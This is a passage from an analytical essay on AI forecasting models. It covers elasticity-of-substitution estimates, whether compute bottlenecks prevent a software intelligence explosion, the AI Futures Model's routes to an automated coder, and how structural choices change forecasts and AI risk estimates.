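Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) are for capital and labour in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 analysis by Gechert and colleagues, which pooled many earlier studies and found an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021, and Young found 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025. When capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it in tasks that machines already do and also give machines new tasks. The estimates include both responses, so they should be higher than σ between tasks, which takes the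 division of work as fixed. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat them as upper bounds on σ between tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of income that goes to computers. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Computers and related technology earned 4.3% of American business income around 2000 and earn about 3% now, even though computing power has multiplied. This suggests a σ below 1, but perhaps not far below. Restrepo's figures imply that the world's computing power has grown about a thousandfold since 2007 alone. In a CES function with fixed weights, a thousandfold increase that lowers the share from 4.3% to 3% implies a σ of about 0.95. With a σ of 0.3, the share would have fallen to almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti can answer that computers also took over new tasks, which pushed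 their share back up. That is plausible, but it means the evidence fits either a low σ with rapid automation or a high σ with little automation.

The choice of σ also affects estimates of how fast machines improved in the past. From the same American data, Jones and Tonetti infer that machines improved at least 2.2 percentage points a year faster than people if σ is 0.1, and 6.2 points faster if it is 0.5. A forecaster who changes σ therefore also has to re-estimate this difference.

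Probably none of these estimates apply to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, combines AI and workers in a CES function and notes that the existing estimates are for traditional capital. A lathe or a lorry needs an operator, so buying more of them without hiring anyone soon becomes pointless, whereas an AI that does a whole job needs no operator. Machines have sometimes replaced a whole occupation, such as lift operators, but national statistics mix these cases with a far larger number of machines that assist people.

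Recent experience with AI is similarly mixed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recommended in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the many things they do besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because self-driving cars take over the entire job. If he is right about both, no single σ describes how easily AI replaces people.

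Economists have to choose an elasticity of substitution, and they choose quite different values. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets σ between workers and AI at 2, more than six times Jones and Tonetti's value between tasks. The two values describe different kinds of replacement, so they don't conflict. But the model also needs a second elasticity, between ordinary capital, such as buildings, and the combined work of people and AI. With σ at 2, more AI raises wages only if this second elasticity is above about 0.67. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are lower. If they are the right guide, AI would reduce wages in this model, but the baseline sets the second elasticity at 1, so wages rise.

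### Can one σ hold over a million-fold change?

A constant σ can at best describe a limited range of input quantities. Nobody has observed σ stay constant while an input grew a millionfold, and the CES function can give implausible results at the extremes. For example, if AI labour is a separate input and σ is below 1, the function implies that an economy without AI produces nothing, but economies produced output for centuries before AI existed.

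Small changes in AI labour also provide little evidence about σ. When AI labour rises tenfold in the first worked example, output is 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 if σ is 2, and a moderate error in measuring anything else could hide much of that gap. After a million-fold rise, output is more than 100,000 times higher if σ is 2 than if it is 0.5.

Even a perfect measurement might not help, because σ can change for a good economic reason. Take the two tasks with a σ of 0.5 between them once more. Suppose AI does the second task as well as a person but is hopeless at the first, needing 1,000 units of AI labour to replace one person. While AI labour is scarce, it all goes to the second task. Once there are more than about 32 units, some of it is worth using even where it is a thousand times less efficient:

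| AI labour | Output if AI can only do the second task | Output if AI can also do the first, badly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 190 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | about 1,900 |

An economist who observed this economy up to 30 units would correctly measure σ as 0.5, calculate a ceiling of 2 and be wrong by a factor of almost a thousand. This illustrates Restrepo's argument that if AI is bad at a task, that only raises the cost of automating it. The low estimates of σ are therefore compatible with very fast growth later, if AI can do the remaining tasks at any finite cost.

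The error could also go the other way. The easiest replacements tend to come first, so σ may fall as AI spreads to work where customers want a person, such as teaching young children or professional sport. Restrepo doubts that many would insist on a human therapist if vast amounts of computing power could provide a far better one. Even if that is right, something other than human labour may become scarce. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the main limits after 2030. GATE lets users include a fixed factor such as land or natural resources, but combines it with everything else in Cobb-Douglas form. If that factor has a weight of 5%, a million-fold increase in all other inputs still raises output about 500,000-fold. With a σ below 1, output would have a ceiling, as there was for human labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same CES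 function to AI companies, where the scarce input could be the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

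## Can the same evidence support opposite conclusions about AI improving itself?

AI researchers come up with ideas and use computing power to test them. If AI systems took over the thinking, a company could have a million researchers but no more chips than before. Some forecasters expect research would then speed up enormously, while others expect most of the new researchers would be waiting for compute. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each employee. Forethought's main takeaway was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, even with 900 times as much thinking.

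In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu add compute to the standard equation for research progress. In the notation used earlier, it becomes

dA/dt = δ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1−β).

*K* is the compute available for research, *L* is the amount of thinking, and F is a CES function that combines them. Once AI can replace a human researcher, *L* grows in proportion to software efficiency *A*, while *K* stays fixed. The result then depends on σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace compute.

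If σ is above 1, thinking alone can keep raising F, and progress explodes if λ/β is above 1, as in models without compute. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute puts a ceiling on F. Progress can then explode only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier to find over time. In that case a fixed team of humans could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The table applies their conditions to the earlier example with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5:

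| σ between compute and thinking | Condition for an explosion | Each doubling of *A* eventually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β above 1 | 16% less time than the last |
| Exactly 1, with a two-thirds weight on compute | λ/β above 3 | 19% more time than the last |
| Below 1 | β below 0 | 41% more time than the last |

With σ below 1, doublings eventually slow down as much as they would with a fixed human workforce.

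### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined compute and staff between 2014 and 2024. If each company minimises its costs, σ follows from how this mix changed with relative prices:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The result was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

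This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each test needs more compute as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version whose input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They defined this as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Using the same companies and years, they estimated σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

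As a simplified example, suppose that staff numbers and wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company uses 100 times as much compute for both research and training. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices. Since 100 is 10², σ is 2. But a near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number of experiments per employee despite this tenfold price increase, so σ is 0.

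Whitfill and Wu also calculated wider standard errors that allow for mistakes in the data, 0.66 for the first version and 0.42 for the second. Even with these, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, each more than two standard errors away. Someone who saw only one version would think the data had settled the question.

### How good are the data?

The companies do not publish their research compute. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The second estimate also controls for training compute, which is always three times the research compute to be explained. Once the two cancel out, only headcount is left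 to explain, so the estimate of −0.10 describes only how headcount moved with prices.

The one-third ratio now looks doubtful. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Everything else, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, cost about nine times as much as the final runs at OpenAI and three and a half times as much at MiniMax. If the true ratio differed from one third by the same factor everywhere, the estimates of σ would not change, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. But the ratio clearly varies between companies, and these figures don't show how it has changed over time.

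The other data have problems too, since the staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, hardly changes the results (2.30 and −0.01). Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49 for raw compute, but the standard error is large enough that the true value could be below 1. Another way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call that result qualitatively similar, although it falls on the other side of the threshold. In practice 0.89 and 1 might be hard to tell apart for a long time, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is nearly 300 times today's research effort.

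Whitfill and Wu give a reason to prefer each version. The raw-compute version relies on better data. But if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should leave σ unchanged, and it changes σ completely. This test is weaker than it seems, because training compute is a fixed multiple of the research compute on the other side of the equation, so adding it would probably change σ even if raw compute were the right input.

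Chan and colleagues conclude from this evidence that an explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether it does.

### Replies to the compute objection

Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, sceptics borrowed σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for capital and labour in American manufacturing. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), partly by working out what such values would mean for AI research. The table extends that calculation and shows how many times faster research would go with more thinking and the same compute, if both have equal weights and λ is 1:

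| σ | Twice the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | about 330 | about 32,000 | none |

Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. At a σ of 0.71, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make today's research even six times as fast, even though they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise all of a company's software. Davidson therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, 100,000 times as much thinking speeds up research 20-fold if σ is 0.83 and 316-fold if it is 1. The ceilings also depend on the equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8, so anyone who considers ceilings below 30 implausible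 would need a σ of about 0.9 or more.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from other industries apply. Those estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the typical one.

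Another of Davidson's replies changes the equation to reflect that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Thinking and experiments then both grow in proportion to *A*, and so does F. The condition for an explosion is again that λ/β is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that more efficient software doesn't allow more of them if companies keep using all their compute for the largest possible models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. Near-frontier experiments must therefore have become scarcer, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

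This counts heavily against a σ of exactly 0. Whitfill and Wu assume in their data that the number of experiments stayed constant, so at σ = 0 the extra staff hired since 2014 would have contributed nothing. Progress could then have stayed steady only if ideas were not getting harder to find, or if researchers were getting better at learning from small tests. If human researchers were improving in this way, AI researchers might too. However, Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the evidence for steady progress is weak.

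Forecasters also disagree about the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. Davidson thinks the returns to research effort would then be comfortably high enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of AI companies' research spending, so an explosion requires λ/β above 3. Their central estimates, 1.26 and 1.89, are well below that. Here the functional form is the same, and much depends on a parameter, the weight on compute.

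After allowing for compute bottlenecks, Davidson puts the overall chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. Davidson defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without additional hardware.

### What Tadepalli's 49% leaves out

Companies also need compute to run the AI researchers themselves, which is the only use of compute in Tadepalli's model. The model divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. The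 efficiency returns are the 1.07 given earlier. The other formula is

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort].

Both returns must be above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how progress develops.

Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizons and assumed that the share of research hours spent on tasks above a given length follows a power law. With the fitted exponent of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Horizons double every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to better software. In continuously compounded terms, the human share of tasks then shrinks by about 116% a year while research staff grow by 86%. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45. But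 the exponent comes from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Fitting the power law to all tasks longer than one hour gives an exponent of 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 200,000 draws. Capability returns were above 1 in 85% of draws, but both returns were above 1 in only 49%. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurred, while uncertainty about σ accounted for only 2%. Tadepalli varied σ, which in this model measures how well one research task can make up for another, only between 0 and 0.83. Even at 0, with the other inputs at their central values, capability returns would be about 1.35. In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ decides the outcome because it applies to compute for experiments, which software progress does not increase.

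Tadepalli states that the model leaves out compute for experiments and that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The simulation varies six uncertain numbers but keeps the model's structure fixed, and in every draw AI researchers have enough compute to test their ideas. If a compute shortage would rule out an explosion, the correct share would be 0%, whatever the six numbers are. A forecaster who otherwise trusted the model, but thought a shortage had a 50% chance of ruling out an explosion, would have to reduce 49% to about 25%.

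Experiment compute does affect the simulation indirectly. The highest growth rate Tadepalli allows for research effort, 115% a year, includes past growth in experiment compute and would lower the efficiency returns to 0.8. This adjusts the historical estimate but doesn't limit future experiments. The model also omits factors that could make an explosion more likely. For example, if AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would treat that only as an efficiency gain.

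### More copies or better models?

Even with unlimited experiments, running more copies of the same AI might stop helping. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research to picking apples with robots that can reach only the lower branches. Suppose today's AI can find 40% of the remaining improvements. Enough copies will soon find all of that 40%, and more copies will then add nothing until there is a better model. Progress therefore jumps with each new model and then slows, whereas in the standard research equation additional researchers always help.

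AI self-improvement sustains itself only if there are enough improvements just out of reach. Suppose one generation of AI finds 100 improvements, which bring 80 more within reach of the next generation. If this ratio stays the same, later generations find 80, 64, 51 and so on, and the total never exceeds 500. If each 100 improvements instead bring 120 more within reach, every generation finds more than the one before.

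The evidence Cunningham and Shetty cite dates from early 2026. An AI agent set up by the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training in two days. About 20 helped, together cutting training time by about 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, people had devised a new optimisation method that cut the time by 21%, while two changes contributed by AI saved about 1% each. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but larger gains from newer models would fit the apple-picking model too. The important question is whether the gains grow from one generation to the next. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out compute for experiments.

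Cunningham and colleagues use a more general model, which adds up the feedback loops between algorithms and AI capabilities. In this model, a shortage of experiment compute weakens the link from more capable AI to better algorithms. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain per point since the launch of coding agents at 9%, though it has been rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

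### What would settle the dispute?

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but an acceleration like this can't settle the question while companies are also adding compute. A better test would vary thinking and compute separately. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both inputs and using AI labour in place of human labour.

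Using AI labour would make σ much easier to estimate, because a company could run 1,000 times as many AI agents for an experiment but could not hire that many people. In the table of speed-ups above, values of σ from 0.71 to 2.58 are hard to tell apart when thinking doubles but easy to tell apart when it rises 1,000-fold.

If the extra agents achieved little, they might be short of compute, or they might already have found everything within their reach. Giving some groups more compute would help to tell these explanations apart, because it should restore progress only if compute was the limit.

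A different experiment could show whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments are the right input. Researchers would rank new algorithms by their performance in small training runs, then check whether the ranking holds in much larger ones. The raw-compute version is closer to the truth if tests of a fixed size remain informative as the largest models grow, and the near-frontier version is closer if the tests have to grow with the models. Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations have enough compute to run this experiment at the largest scale.

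AI companies could also publish how much compute they use for experiments of each size, year by year. Whitfill and Wu could then replace the one-third assumption with measurements and see whether their two estimates still disagree.

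## How often do AI forecasts vary their structure?

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers because they ran the same analysis with two definitions of one input. The sample used here to see how common such tests are has six models, one of them in two versions. The two oldest are Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) and Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023). The others are GATE (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's analysis of software feedback loops (2025), the AI Futures Model (December 2025 and August 2026), and a simpler timelines model by Thomas Kwa of METR (2026). The sample is small and consists of models that other forecasters discuss a lot, so it can't give a rate for the whole field.

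Cotra's report estimates when companies could afford to train AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It estimates the compute required in six ways, including one based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood (5% weight) and another based on all the computation performed over the course of evolution (10% weight). Davidson's model added feedback from AI to research, which Cotra's model had left out.

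In Kwa's model, the share of AI research that AI can do follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of effective compute. If AI does a share *f* of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, so they get 1/(1 − *f*) times as much done. In an exchange with a developer of the AI Futures Model, Kwa supposed that *f* was 20% at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The sigmoid makes the logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*) rise steadily as effective compute multiplies, and between those dates it rose by 0.88. If it kept rising by that much each year, *f* would reach 95% about four years after the second date. Kwa had derived the 37.5% from a speed-up of 1.6 on the AI Futures Project's website. The developer corrected that speed-up to 1.8, which raises *f* to 44% and shortens the four years to less than three.

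Kwa's median date for 99% automation was around 2032. The developer thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of this happening before 2040, and questioned whether a logistic curve was a reasonable functional form. Kwa agreed that their own views were more uncertain than the model's results.

The table shows how each model handles its main structural choices:

| Model | Fixed | Turned into a parameter | Replaced with an alternative | What the published interval covers |
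|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | AI arrives once enough training compute is affordable; AI does not speed up research | limits on spending and algorithmic progress | six ways to estimate the compute required | required compute, including the choice among the six; other trends follow a best guess |
| Davidson (2023) | CES function over tasks; standard research equation | σ, returns to research, compute gap between partial and full automation | none in the main simulation | parameters |
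| GATE (2025) | σ below 1; automation eventually reaches 100% | σ, weight of a fixed factor such as land | users can choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks | no headline interval |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | standard research equation; AI does all the research | returns to research | none in the calculation | returns to research only |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | standard research equation; sigmoid for coding automation | how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | none in the main forecast | parameters |
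| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | the same | the same, plus the growth of coding speed-up | three routes to the date of full coding automation | parameters and the choice of route |
| Kwa (2026) | sigmoid for research automation; standard research equation | steepness of the sigmoid, returns to research | none | parameters |

Every model turns some structural choice into a parameter, but only Cotra's and the August version of the AI Futures Model include alternative methods in the headline forecast. In both, the alternatives concern what AI needs to reach a milestone. The other five models all represent research progress with the power-law form that goes back to Jones, so their intervals don't allow for Ord's A × log(A) or for a fixed generation time.

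Smaller analyses vary their structure more often. Epoch AI compared several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. In a note on how much AI speeds up researchers, METR (2026) combined coding and other work using both a Cobb-Douglas and a CES function. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes only that half ten times as productive, Cobb-Douglas gives a speed-up of 3.2, while a CES function with σ = 0.5 gives 1.8. Swapping one equation is easy in a calculation this small but harder in a large model, where many other equations depend on it.

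### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates AI research as a loop. Effective compute determines how capable AI is. The model converts the logarithm of effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the best AI at 161 points in August 2026 and gaining 15 a year. Capability then determines the share of coding tasks AI can do. This share follows a sigmoid with a ceiling above 100%, so AI can eventually do every coding task. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, some tasks would always need people, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic.

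Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, to get research effort. AI's taste grows as a power of effective compute. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they surpass, and the company's overall taste is the average of those who remain. Overall taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers and faster once everyone relies on AI. Research effort goes into the standard equation for software progress, and that progress raises effective compute, which further improves AI's taste.

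The model's first milestone is the automated coder, which AI reaches when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, the forecast date for this milestone depended on how long a time horizon an automated coder needs and how fast horizons grow. A physicist who commented on the model objected to superexponential horizon growth. The AI Futures Project replied that users could already get a plain exponential by setting one parameter to 1. According to Kwa, this setting put full coding automation around 2049, while Lifland's median at the time was early 2032.

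### Three routes to the automated coder

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that disagreement about superexponential horizons can lead to "vastly different predictions". It was also unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the December model, Lifland's estimate of the required horizon was 125 years and Kokotajlo's was 3 years. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, as Kokotajlo estimated at the time, that difference alone changes the forecast by about two and a half years.

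They therefore added two other routes. One extrapolates coding speed-up, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue.

The speed-up route has a simple version that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. If the required speed-up were 32, the full model's median, the date would be less than four months later. The starting value matters more:

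| Speed-up in August 2026 | Basis | Months to a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | average from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

METR thought its study understated the speed-up, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overstated the speed-up. Better data could reduce these measurement errors, but nobody can yet measure the time horizon at which a company would dismiss its programmers.

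In the full model, the speed-up's doubling time shrinks as AI approaches full automation, and AI's help with research also speeds up capability growth. A reader quoted the AI Futures Project's website as saying that Kokotajlo's median under this model is October 2027, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range from November 2026 to May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than in the simple version, though some of the difference may come from drawing parameters at random instead of using only their medians.

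The revenue route assumes that revenue grows exponentially with the capability index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or about tenfold a year at the pace of August 2026. The forecasters expected a slowdown and set current growth at five- to sevenfold a year. They also had to guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first built an automated coder. The equation leaves out revenue growth unrelated to capability, such as when a company devotes more of its compute to customers.

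Each forecaster chose weights for the three routes (coding speed-up, time horizons and revenue), and the model combined the results. All three forecasters gave coding speed-up the most weight, with Kokotajlo giving it 49.9%.

### How independent are the routes?

All three routes gave similar dates. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied, was struck that the routes agreed independently and took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement adds some support, since the guesses could easily have led to dates years apart and the forecast no longer depends on the time-horizon route alone.

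However, the three routes differ only in how they estimate the capability level of an automated coder. The rest of the model turns that level into a date, so the routes can agree even if that step is wrong. Suppose each route puts the automated coder 20 index points away. At 15 points a year, all three give 16 months. If progress slows to 10 points a year, all three are eight months too early.

The three trends also draw on overlapping evidence. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, coding speed-up concerns the same kind of work, and coding tools bring in a growing share of AI revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If AI were improving at well-defined coding tasks but not at the rest of an engineer's job, all three trends could still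 keep rising for a while.

The same people also chose the parameters for all three routes. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple speed-up calculation before setting its parameters.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra methods. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. Averaging three methods reduces the typical error to about 7 months if their errors are independent, but only to about 11 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With that correlation, the methods will also usually agree whether or not they are right.

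Kokotajlo also made a check that did not use the model's equations. Events had moved at about 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would put it in early 2028. This method is more independent, although many of the same people wrote the scenario.

The three forecasters disagreed with each other more than Kokotajlo's three routes did. Their final dates for the automated coder, which include adjustments made outside the model, were:

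| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters used the same equations, so the 26-month gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians comes from differences in parameters, route weights and personal adjustments. Adding routes did little to reduce the forecasters' disagreement. A commenter noted that the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland was not shrinking even as the forecast dates approached, and one of the forecasters called this somewhat concerning.

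### Data, parameters or structure?

The largest structural change to the model came in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project revised how it models research automation. This helped push the forecast dates back by several years.

In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, this time citing new data and parameter values but no change of equation. They added new AI systems and METR's revised task set. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from 3 years to 1. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

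The August update changed the model's structure in two places but moved the dates only slightly. The forecasters added the new routes and accounted for the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, which they had discovered the model left out. This omission is a version of Ord's objection about generation time. Correcting it made progress after the automated coder somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The model had been public for months by then, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that it may contain similar omissions nobody has thought of yet.

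The November update made a much larger difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that overall AI progress was 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

They kept the model's equations and parameter distributions and selected the simulation runs in which AI had produced about that much acceleration. They also made several simpler extrapolations. Their main target was now a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

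| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Toy model by Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
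| Exponential growth in speed-ups reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Before the update, Kokotajlo expected this milestone soonest, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Afterwards, all the update's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. New data prompted the revision, and selecting runs indirectly changed the parameters by favouring combinations that produce fast acceleration. The main model's structure stayed the same, but the simpler methods introduced other structures, and their dates span more than a year.

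Selecting runs that match new evidence is a reasonable way to update parameters, but it doesn't correct a wrong equation. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 runs match, fewer than 400 remain. Those runs may match because their parameters are right, or because unusual parameters compensate for a structural mistake. The forecast also depends on which evidence the runs must match. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining runs were accelerating less quickly. Lifland and colleagues considered both parameter errors and modelling errors as explanations for the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

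Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to a part of the structure that the new evidence doesn't test. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. In the model, further AI research leads to this milestone, as it does to the earlier ones. Many people who expect slower progress think this step depends on something else, such as collecting data in fields outside AI research. METR measured only the speed of AI research, so someone who expected a later bottleneck could accept its findings in full and still reject the forecast.

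Tadepalli also questioned how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic had probably given its more productive researchers more compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast by itself. If overall progress doubled in speed, everything else would account for a factor of about 1.6. This is only a little below 1.7, so doubling experiment compute would not by itself overturn the November update. Tadepalli's stronger evidence is a survey in which OpenAI researchers said how much compute or staff they would give up to keep using the newest AI. From their answers, Tadepalli calculated a labour speed-up of about 1.3, far below the sevenfold figure Tadepalli had earlier used to explain the acceleration.

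### A review of AI risk models

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often AI timeline or growth models vary their structure. The closest work is a 2023 review of AI risk models by Froolow, a health economics modeller. Froolow searched three online forums where AI safety researchers publish and found many ways of estimating parameters, including surveys, prediction markets and biological anchors, but only one fully specified structure, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. It breaks an AI catastrophe into a series of steps and multiplies their probabilities.

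The count of one depends on how strictly the reviewer defines a published model, and the search is now more than three years old. The search also covers models of risk, which produce a probability of catastrophe and use equations that have little in common with those for research progress. Still, Froolow also tested what changing a model's structure would do.

Carlsmith's calculation gives the probability that every step towards catastrophe happens, but it doesn't model when the steps happen or whether something might prevent the catastrophe first. Froolow kept the steps but added the time between them, along with the possibility that researchers find a complete solution to AI alignment or an unrelated catastrophe happens first. Froolow then ran this model thousands of times with parameters from a survey of people who work on AI risk. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control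 AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The added processes can only interrupt a catastrophe, so they were bound to lower the estimate. How much they lower it depends on further assumptions, such as that alignment is solved in a single step, after which the risk is zero. Another structural change could have raised the estimate. Froolow mentions the argument by AI safety researcher Nate Soares that catastrophe may be the default and that several things must go right to avoid it. The example therefore shows that structure can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the true risk is lower.

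### Why modellers seldom vary structure

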